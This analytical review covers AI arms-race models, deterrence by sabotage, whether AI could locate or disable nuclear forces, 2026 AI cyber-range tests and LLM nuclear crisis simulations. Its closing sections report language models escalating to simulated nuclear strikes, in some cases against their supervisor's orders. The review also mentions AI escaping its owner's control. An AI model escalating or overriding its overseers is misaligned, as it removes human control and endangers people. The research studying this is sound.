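The result is worse still if each state thinks its own AI is the safer one. Suppose a state gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 60%. With D at 200, going first has an extra benefit of 0.2 × 200 = 40, because it prevents the rival's more dangerous deployment. That exceeds the cost of 10, so the state would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it. The extra benefit grows with D, so in this version a bigger potential catastrophe speeds up the race.

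Tan's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the loser could count on 40% of the value, the threshold for going first in the example would rise from 12.5 to 62.5. At about 44%, the suicide region would disappear. Tan therefore proposes that states agree in advance to share the gains. This proposal has the same commitment problem, since a state with total dominance could keep the gains for itself. Tan also suggests requiring the deployer to post a large deposit and forfeit it if it deploys without a safety certificate, but it's hard to see who could collect from a nuclear power.

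The damage drops out because Tan compares going first only with coming second and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, not because the winner takes all. Suppose a state in the example thinks its rival will deploy with probability q if it waits, and that otherwise nobody will. Waiting is then worth −40q, and going first is better only if q is above 45%. If the damage doubles, q has to be above 72.5%, so a larger catastrophe does encourage restraint when the rival might also hold back.

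This may explain why other models give different answers. Tan describes a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which stable cooperation becomes possible once the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of moving first. States in the RAND model choose before the race begins, whereas those in Tan's model are already racing. Root (2026) also finds that adding existential risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

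Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives and the fear of retaliation restrains both sides. AGI removes this restraint in the model because Tan assumes that it gives the winner complete military dominance. But whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent is disputed. The model can show how states might behave if they believed it could, but it is not evidence that this belief would be correct.

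### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two premises behind such proposals: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these premises make a race self-defeating.

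If both are true, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its existence and may attack it. Katzke and Futerman think the rival could use cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The project could avoid this danger if rivals did not understand its purpose, but then there would be no race to win. It could also try to stay secret, but would probably fail at the scale required. Rivals might hold back if they expected to win themselves, but that implies a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

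Espionage does not resolve the dangers of racing for a decisive AI lead. The lead disappears if rivals can steal the research, and they have more reason to attack if they cannot.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the system it had built. Any system able to overpower the world's armies could destroy its owner if it escaped control. A decisive lead also probably requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy would survive such a concentration of power, although protecting democracy is the usual American reason for racing.

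They conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their description.) With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Checks on AI projects, such as monitoring their hardware, could give a state that much confidence even if they were far from perfect.

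The 11% figure depends on the payoff to the state left behind. Katzke and Futerman set it at 0, only slightly worse than the 1 from a mutual race, but people who want to race think that falling behind would be a disaster. If that payoff were −100, a state would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would not race. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race might also end in disaster, so its payoff should fall too. The two sides would then disagree about which disaster is worse and more likely, which a payoff table cannot settle.

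Their argument will not persuade someone who rejects the premise that AI can give one country a decisive advantage. They accept this, and expect that if progress is gradual, it will spread between countries and leave none decisively ahead. In that case, a government can still compete for a general lead in technology, but it has no reason to treat the competition as a fight for survival.

### Deterrence by sabotage

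Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to threaten AI projects, but they hope the threat will keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A state would not make an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

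Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) combines a forecast that states will sabotage rivals' AI projects with a strategy of using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. The forecast could be right even if the strategy failed, since states might sabotage one another's projects for years without deterring anybody. MAIM is also only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because a second strike punishes an attack that has already happened, while MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what it thinks a research project is about to achieve.

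Critics doubt that a state could detect a rival's approach to a decisive lead in time to stop it. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), proposals to halt AI by force assume that outsiders can detect a stage of progress at which an attack would still prevent smarter-than-human AI. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not whether it is running a customer-service chatbot or training a superintelligence.

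Even with perfect information, the two sides might disagree about when an attack was justified. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI improves in many small steps, and a government that accepted one step will find it hard to explain why the next is intolerable. This objection is serious, but it does not show that deterrence would fail, because nuclear powers have also lived with vague thresholds, such as how badly a conventional war must go before one of them uses nuclear weapons.

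The objection about escalation seems to me harder to answer.

The RAND researcher concludes that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. Companies have strong reasons to keep hackers out, so ordinary security would gradually remove these milder options. Mueller adds that victims may struggle to identify who carried out a covert attack, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. They might also mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage.

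Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate some of these problems. They want states to make the ladder of escalation clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell ordinary AI services from a bid for superintelligence. In a later response to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten such projects anyway, so stabilising measures are needed. This is a fair defence of the measures, most of which would be useful even if MAIM failed. But inspection requires much of the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary, and a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory would be dangerous even far from cities.

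### The case for a faster race

In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view, that the slow approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during the long period when nobody knows how far their rivals have got. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, provided governments could observe one another's progress through published test results, computing power and similar signs.

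She also expects AGI itself to help. Leaders could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and if both sides used similar simulations, they might misread each other less. Fearon, in the same collection, cautions that wars between nuclear powers provide no real test data, so it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts about them were better than anyone else's or badly misleading.

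Whether speed helps depends on how much it raises the annual risk of war. A 2% annual risk adds up to about 33% over twenty years. Three years at 10% add up to about 27%, which would favour Kreps, but three years at 15% add up to about 39%. Nobody knows the real figures. Miles Brundage, who argues against racing in the same collection, thinks speed raises the risk because competitors neglect safety and governments have only weeks or months to react to a change that once took years.

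Kreps's argument also depends on both speed and openness, but a race rewards secrecy. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage. In Tan's analysis, reliable monitoring makes the race less intense while AGI is distant, but near the end of the race it can show the laggard that it is about to lose and prompt it to deploy an unsafe system. That knowledge could also prompt a preventive attack.

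Kreps's timetable may be the most important assumption in the case for speeding up AI development. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty that faster development could shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, that period is already short, and the case for speeding up is much weaker.

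### How long a lead lasts

In December 2026 the strongest public AI models were American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind. That gap is short compared with the years it takes to build a submarine or a missile field. The gap between public models is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because the leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models.

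Older capabilities also become cheap quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. A state that is a year behind can therefore soon afford to use last year's best AI on a large scale, if it can build or obtain a similar model. But the leader's costs fall too, so lower costs alone do not close the gap between the two states' best models.

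A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Suppose one state automates its research six months before its rival. In that time, it does about seven months' worth of work if automation makes research 1.2 times as fast, and five years' worth if automation makes it ten times as fast.

The evidence on this acceleration conflicts. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested the question more directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good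 as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Its forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would more likely than not arrive in 2027.

These findings are less contradictory than they look, because AI can save engineers a great deal of time while contributing few new ideas, and a laboratory's progress also depends on computing power. The findings make a tenfold acceleration in late 2026 hard to believe, but they provide little evidence about 2028.

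Five extra years of research would not automatically produce a five-year military lead. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. This supports Perry World House's view that armed forces absorb AI slowly. Slow adoption also gives rivals time to respond, although a government that expects to lose eventually may see the delay as its last chance to attack.

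Fearon doubts that even a huge economic lead would be decisive against a nuclear power. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which the side that cares more may outbid a stronger rival by accepting more risk. To avoid this contest over risk, a state with AGI would need to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike or block almost every weapon that survived.

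## Technical assessments of whether AI can find or disable nuclear forces

A disarming strike would have to disable an enemy's silos, mobile missiles, submarines and command network at about the same time. Silos don't move, so better searching adds little against them. Whether AI makes such a strike more feasible depends mostly on whether it can help find the mobile missiles and submarines and disable the command network.

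### Mobile missiles on land

To destroy a missile on a truck, an attacker has to search a large area, identify the truck as a launcher, keep track of it, relay its position to a weapon, hit it, and check the damage.

AI helps most with searching and identifying. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Software could learn to recognise launchers from existing photographs, including those of parades in Beijing, and might shrink the area to search by orders of magnitude. False alarms would still be a problem. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other trucks, and the software recognises 99% of the launchers but mistakes one ordinary truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary trucks. Even if it produced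 a tenth as many false alarms, about half of its alerts would be wrong.

Tracking is harder, because the attacker has to keep every launcher in view until the strike. Crews can move in short bursts at night or under cloud, then park in a tunnel or under a bridge. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* describes night and cloud as crucial gaps in current tracking, and radar satellites as the most promising way to close them. Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that drones could watch launchers persistently while software combined their data with other sources in nearly real time. But the drones would have to survive over enemy territory. Even if an attacker had only a 1% chance each hour of losing sight of any given launcher, it would lose about 21 out of 100 within a day and have to find them again.

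Specialists disagreed about whether nuclear forces could be found or disabled well before the current interest in AI. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that the size of the American arsenal left the survival of China's DF-31 missiles in doubt, but questioned whether a proposed American radar satellite system could track them continuously. In 2020, FPRI was more pessimistic about mobile missiles because it saw a growing ability to attack them. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that other scholars vastly underestimate the difficulty because they implicitly assume that crews will use their launchers badly. FPRI and MacDonald could both be right, since an attacker can get much better at hitting launchers and still be far from hitting all of them.

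Relaying the launcher's position and striking it also take time, during which the launcher may be moving. In the following example, a launcher drives at 40 km/h in an unknown direction after a satellite photographs it, and each warhead destroys any launcher within an area of 50 square kilometres.

| Time to read the image | Missile flight time | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
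| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 11,300 km² | 227 |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 1,340 km² | 27 |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 170 km² | 4 |

Reading the image in a minute instead of an hour shrinks the area the launcher could be in by 88%. After that, faster software gains almost nothing, because the missile's flight takes up 30 of the remaining 31 minutes. At 27 warheads per launcher, an attack on 100 launchers would take 2,700 warheads, well above the 1,770 that the United States has deployed. A faster missile would help the attacker much more than faster software. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a submarine could fire a missile on a low trajectory that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. An attacker might also correct a missile's aim in flight, if the satellite could still see the launcher and the link to the missile held. The example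 favours the defender in one respect, because heavy launchers mostly keep to roads and can't drive in every direction.

Software could also speed up the damage check by comparing images from before and after the strike. But this is of limited use against a nuclear power, because a surviving crew could fire before a second missile arrived. Attackers hunting Iran's launchers, by contrast, had days to repeat the cycle of strikes and damage checks.

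### Submarines

Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so navies mostly search for submarines with sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's own noise. It does not reveal the listener, but it gives only the direction of the noise and perhaps a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and waits for the echo, which works better against a quiet submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so it can turn away.

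AI might pick out fainter sounds, but false alarms limit how sensitive it can be. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that searching a large, noisy ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine. If the software is too sensitive, false alarms overwhelm its users, and if it isn't sensitive enough, it misses the submarine. Above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

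Searching for a submarine also takes longer than searching for a stationary target, because the submarine can move into water that the searcher has already covered. If one full sweep of the area takes time T, the probability of having found the submarine by time t is roughly 1 − e^(−t/T). The searcher needs three times T to reach 95% and 4.6 times T to reach 99%. Even at 95% for each submarine, the chance of having found all of a fleet of ten is only 60%, and the searcher would have to keep following the ones it found early. AI that doubled a sensor's range would help by roughly halving T, but the result would still depend on chance.

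Submarines also disturb the Earth's magnetic field, leave a wake and mix water of different temperatures. Pimpale proposes large constellations of satellites, some with radar to detect wakes and others with lasers to detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. Stefanick is much more doubtful. Magnetic effects are detectable only nearby, and although radar can sometimes pick up signs of a submerged submarine at the surface, no public evidence shows that it works reliably against one that is deep and slow. Pimpale argues mainly that AI will make satellites cheap, but adding satellites would not help if a submarine left nothing to detect at the surface.

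Limits on power and communication make it hard for drones to trail submarines. A drone has to match a submarine's speed for long periods, and most lack the endurance. A single drone with passive sonar generally cannot work out how far away its target is, so several have to cooperate, and their messages can reveal their presence. A drone can keep its messages short by processing the sound on board and reporting only what it detects, but this discards faint signals that a central computer might have recognised by combining raw data from many drones. Stefanick therefore thinks drones are unlikely to trail missile submarines covertly and reliably in the next decade or two.

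Covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean with stationary sensors would take about 95,000 of them if each could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away. AI that doubled their range would cut the number to about 24,000, but a navy would still have to power them, collect their data and protect them from sabotage.

Chokepoints greatly reduce the area that must be searched for submarines. Russian submarines heading for the open Atlantic pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Many Chinese submarines heading for the Pacific would use the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide and already has American and Japanese sensors. American submarines have direct access to the open ocean, so an enemy has no comparable place to wait for them.

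Russia and China can avoid chokepoints by keeping their missile submarines in defended waters near home, known as bastions, where their own sensors can detect intruding attack submarines. Suppose an American attack submarine in a bastion would find a missile submarine once in 100 days on average, while the defender's sensors would find the attack submarine three times in the same period. The attack submarine would then have a 75% chance of being detected before it finds a missile submarine. The defender can improve these odds by adding sensors, which are easier to install and maintain close to home.

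Submarines have not always been safe, however. According to Cote (2019), the Cold War oceans hid American missile submarines but not Soviet ones, which American listening arrays could hear. Stefanick quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet submarines were. This is probably the best evidence that a state can lose the undersea part of its second strike. But this tracking depended on American submarines being much quieter than Soviet ones, an advantage Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain over Russia or China. Submarines are now so quiet that a British and a French one, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that ocean warming is also reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

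Forecasts differ widely. In *Transparent Oceans*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University looked ahead to the 2050s and concluded that the advantages of missile submarines are "likely to evaporate", according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020). David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, expects AI to make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. Asia Times reports his forecast alongside Chinese articles claiming that an AI-based system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. It also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, who respond that this would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on how each target sounds. Horowitz (2026), testifying to the commission that advises Congress on China, described Beijing's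 own Transparent Oceans initiative but called his conclusions tentative because so little about it is public.

Stefanick, by contrast, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. In summer 2026, Sanchez also considered a threat to them highly unlikely in the coming decades, because AI offers only a small gain, and only in passive sonar. The sceptics have the better case for the 2030s, because they explain which physical signal each sensor would have to detect and why it is so weak. The 2050s, well after Stefanick's 20 years end, are much harder to predict.

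### Command networks and the cyber results of 2026

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire instead of finding every weapon. A cyberattack on the nuclear command network (NC3) might blind warning sensors, feed them false information, or delay messages between leaders and crews. Even a delay could give the attacker time to hunt for launchers, so the attack could be useful without disabling the whole network. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3. AI does little against a command bunker 700 metres underground, because the main difficulty is destroying the bunker rather than finding it.

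AI became much better at breaking into computer networks in 2026. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that a model had completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and had completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10.

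In December AISI published results from a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the test and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. AISI did not deliberately plant a way into the network. It told the models only to gain control of the company's research systems by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

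Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections. Automated software guarded the machines, but no human or AI team responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. In Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

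An isolated military network would be harder still to attack. The Astra models had a live connection to their target and spent hours testing ideas against it, which an attacker could not do on a network with no outside connection. Someone would have to smuggle malicious code in, perhaps through a supplier, and the code would have to work without a large AI model steering it. AI training data also contains a great deal about Windows, which ran the machines in Zero Energy, but much less about secret military equipment. American NC3 alone includes more than 150 different systems.

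An attacker cannot properly rehearse a cyberattack on a nuclear command network. Winter-Levy notes that testing malware on the real network might look like the start of a first strike, and a replica can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original. The attacker would also have to cut every link between a leader and the missile crews, which would take much more than one administrator's password. If an attack had a 90% chance of cutting each of five independent links, at least one would survive 41% of the time. Even cutting every link might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines, for example, carry a "letter of last resort" that may instruct the commander to launch if the country has been destroyed.

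Some of the differences suggest that the tests may understate the threat. An intelligence agency would have skilled people working alongside the AI, more money and years to prepare, and AISI says its results show only the minimum that the models can do. Zero Energy also ran entirely on the company's own machines, which is unusual for a business but a little closer to a military network. The results are strong evidence that expert hacking is becoming cheap, but much weaker evidence that anyone can disable NC3. The more immediate danger is probably to military contractors, whose networks look more like Zero Energy and may hold the technical details an attacker would need.

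### Whether hiding or finding gains more

Decoys can quickly undo an attacker's progress. In the earlier example, an attacker with a ten-minute missile needed 4 warheads for each launcher, or 400 for 100 launchers. If the defender adds 300 decoys that the attacker's software cannot tell from real launchers, the attacker has 400 targets and needs 1,600 warheads. Decoys become more expensive when the attacker combines several kinds of sensor, because a good decoy has to look right to cameras, radar and heat sensors and also move like a launcher. Submarines can use decoys too. A navy can play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, so that its rival has to work out which sound comes from the real one.

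A defender can also interfere with what the attacker's AI learns. Winter-Levy suggests that states could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data that a rival uses to train its missile defences. Launcher exercises might mislead a rival's AI in the same way, since a crew that always parks in forests during peacetime could park under motorway bridges in a crisis. Defenders can also use AI, for example to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and they have access to the code and equipment that an attacker has to guess at. It is still unclear whether AI will help cyber defenders or attackers more.

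Pimpale makes the best case that AI will favour the side trying to find nuclear forces over the side trying to hide them. The side with better AI could automate most of the engineering behind satellites, interceptors and missiles, while its rival still paid the old prices. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, each new missile would cost ten times as much as stopping it.

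But that is a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and attackers can add decoys that cost much less than either. Defence against a large arsenal is also very expensive to begin with. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

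For now, the side hiding its nuclear weapons seems to have the advantage, at least if its forces are large and varied. The attacker has to find nearly every weapon, while the defender needs only a few to survive and has inexpensive ways to protect them. The advantage would shrink if AI improved faster than the defender could respond.

### Real and feared vulnerability

A state can underestimate or overestimate its own vulnerability. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt when the United States became good at tracking its submarines, so its response may for a time have fallen short of the danger. The Livermore proposal to put American missiles on trucks may reflect an overestimate of the danger.

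Fear that AI can find or disable nuclear forces can do harm even if it is mistaken. In *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND researchers argued that the main danger was AI encouraging people to take potentially apocalyptic risks, not a machine starting a war by itself. Pimpale expects governments to change their policies before anyone has finished building the satellites and interceptors, which could happen even if the engineering forecasts are wrong.

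To launch a first strike, an attacker would have to trust its own AI. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons. The attacker's doubts about its AI protect the defender, but the defender cannot see them and may assume that the attacker is more confident than it is.

Cyber operations make misjudgement especially likely. Technicians who find foreign code in a warning network may not be able to tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. Even if the intruder only wanted information, the government now has reason to wonder what else is in the network and whether its orders would get through.

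States could reduce some of this uncertainty by testing how easily their own forces can be found. A government could buy commercial satellite images and use the best available AI to hunt for its own launchers, or send its attack submarines after its missile submarines. If these forces were easy to find, it would know the problem was real. Difficulty finding them would provide some reassurance, but the government still wouldn't know what a rival's secret sensors could detect.

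## Crisis simulations and survey experiments

Engineers can estimate how many launchers an attacker would miss, but not how a frightened government would respond. To study how people might act in a nuclear crisis, researchers have had AI models play national leaders, and have asked politicians and the public how they would react to a nuclear threat backed by an automated system. These researchers can change one detail of a crisis and see what difference it makes, which historians cannot do.

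### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three large language models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so one had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army.

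Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. They chose from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each move a score from −95 to 1,000. The nuclear moves were:

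- 125 to 350: announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, moving them forward, setting off a test explosion, or threatening the enemy's forces
- 450: a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on a military target
- 575 and 725: a nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland, or several tactical strikes
- 850 and 950: threats to destroy the enemy's cities
- 1,000: all-out nuclear war

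Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Share of appearances reaching | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 available moves involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them in the tournament. The mildest move any model made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. After a move at 450 or above, the opponent de-escalated 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

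### What the 95% figure counts

Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies the 95% figure to tactical nuclear use, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* applies it to threats of nuclear strikes. Payne gives 95% for both. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides made a nuclear signal (125 or higher). Also in 20 of the 21, at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical use (450 or higher).

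But the threats against cities score 850 and 950, so a game could count as tactical use even if neither side had fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions that models made such threats three times before either side had used one. Fewer than 20 games may therefore have included an actual nuclear strike.

The figure is also a share of games rather than moves. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 9% chance of reaching 450, about 95% of games would include at least one such move. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model reached this level in at most 11% of its moves.

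The same critique objects to how Payne simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a move at 125 or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher, and never with a lower one. This happened 46 times, and Payne's totals include the results. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents of this kind, after GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The 14% for GPT-5.2 in the table is therefore a poor guide to what the model would choose. Accidents that only escalate may still be realistic, since accidents would probably seldom calm a real nuclear crisis.

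The scoring rules seem a bigger problem. Whichever side made the higher move gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction followed only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a model that launched alone could win. In reality, its victim might still be able to retaliate from submarines at sea. The game didn't guarantee a second strike, which left much less to deter a player from escalating.

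### How deadlines changed the results

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached 450 in only one of its six appearances. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached 450 in all of them. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900. Claude escalated about as far in both conditions, but it won all six of its games without a deadline and only two of six with one.

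Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 cautious until defeat looked certain. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI has not published the details of the training. If Payne is right, a model could pass a safety test with no time limit and behave very differently in a crisis with a deadline.

However, the games with deadlines also had different stories. Most of the open-ended games concerned a rising power challenging a declining one, and the rest concerned nervous allies. In one of the deadline scenarios, Payne told the models that a nuclear attack was coming and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A model might escalate after reading that even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

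The best evidence for a deadline effect is probably a scenario about mining rights, because neither side's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still escalated as high as 450 in one game and 725 in another, and won both. But the side with more territory after 15 turns would get all the minerals, which Payne said would decide technological leadership for a generation. This is close to the winner-takes-all assumption in Tan's model of an AI race. To find out whether the deadline or the prize mattered more, researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without each.

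### Earlier and later tests of AI models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight imaginary countries run by the same model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. All five models sometimes escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

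Later models have not obviously improved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. The models Payne tested also seem more calculating than those of 2024. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its moves.

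Simple changes to a model's instructions or settings can greatly reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to write down thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Removing almost all the randomness from its answers cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But a different instruction could presumably make a model more aggressive, and a military under pressure may not include one that encourages de-escalation.

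In the largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

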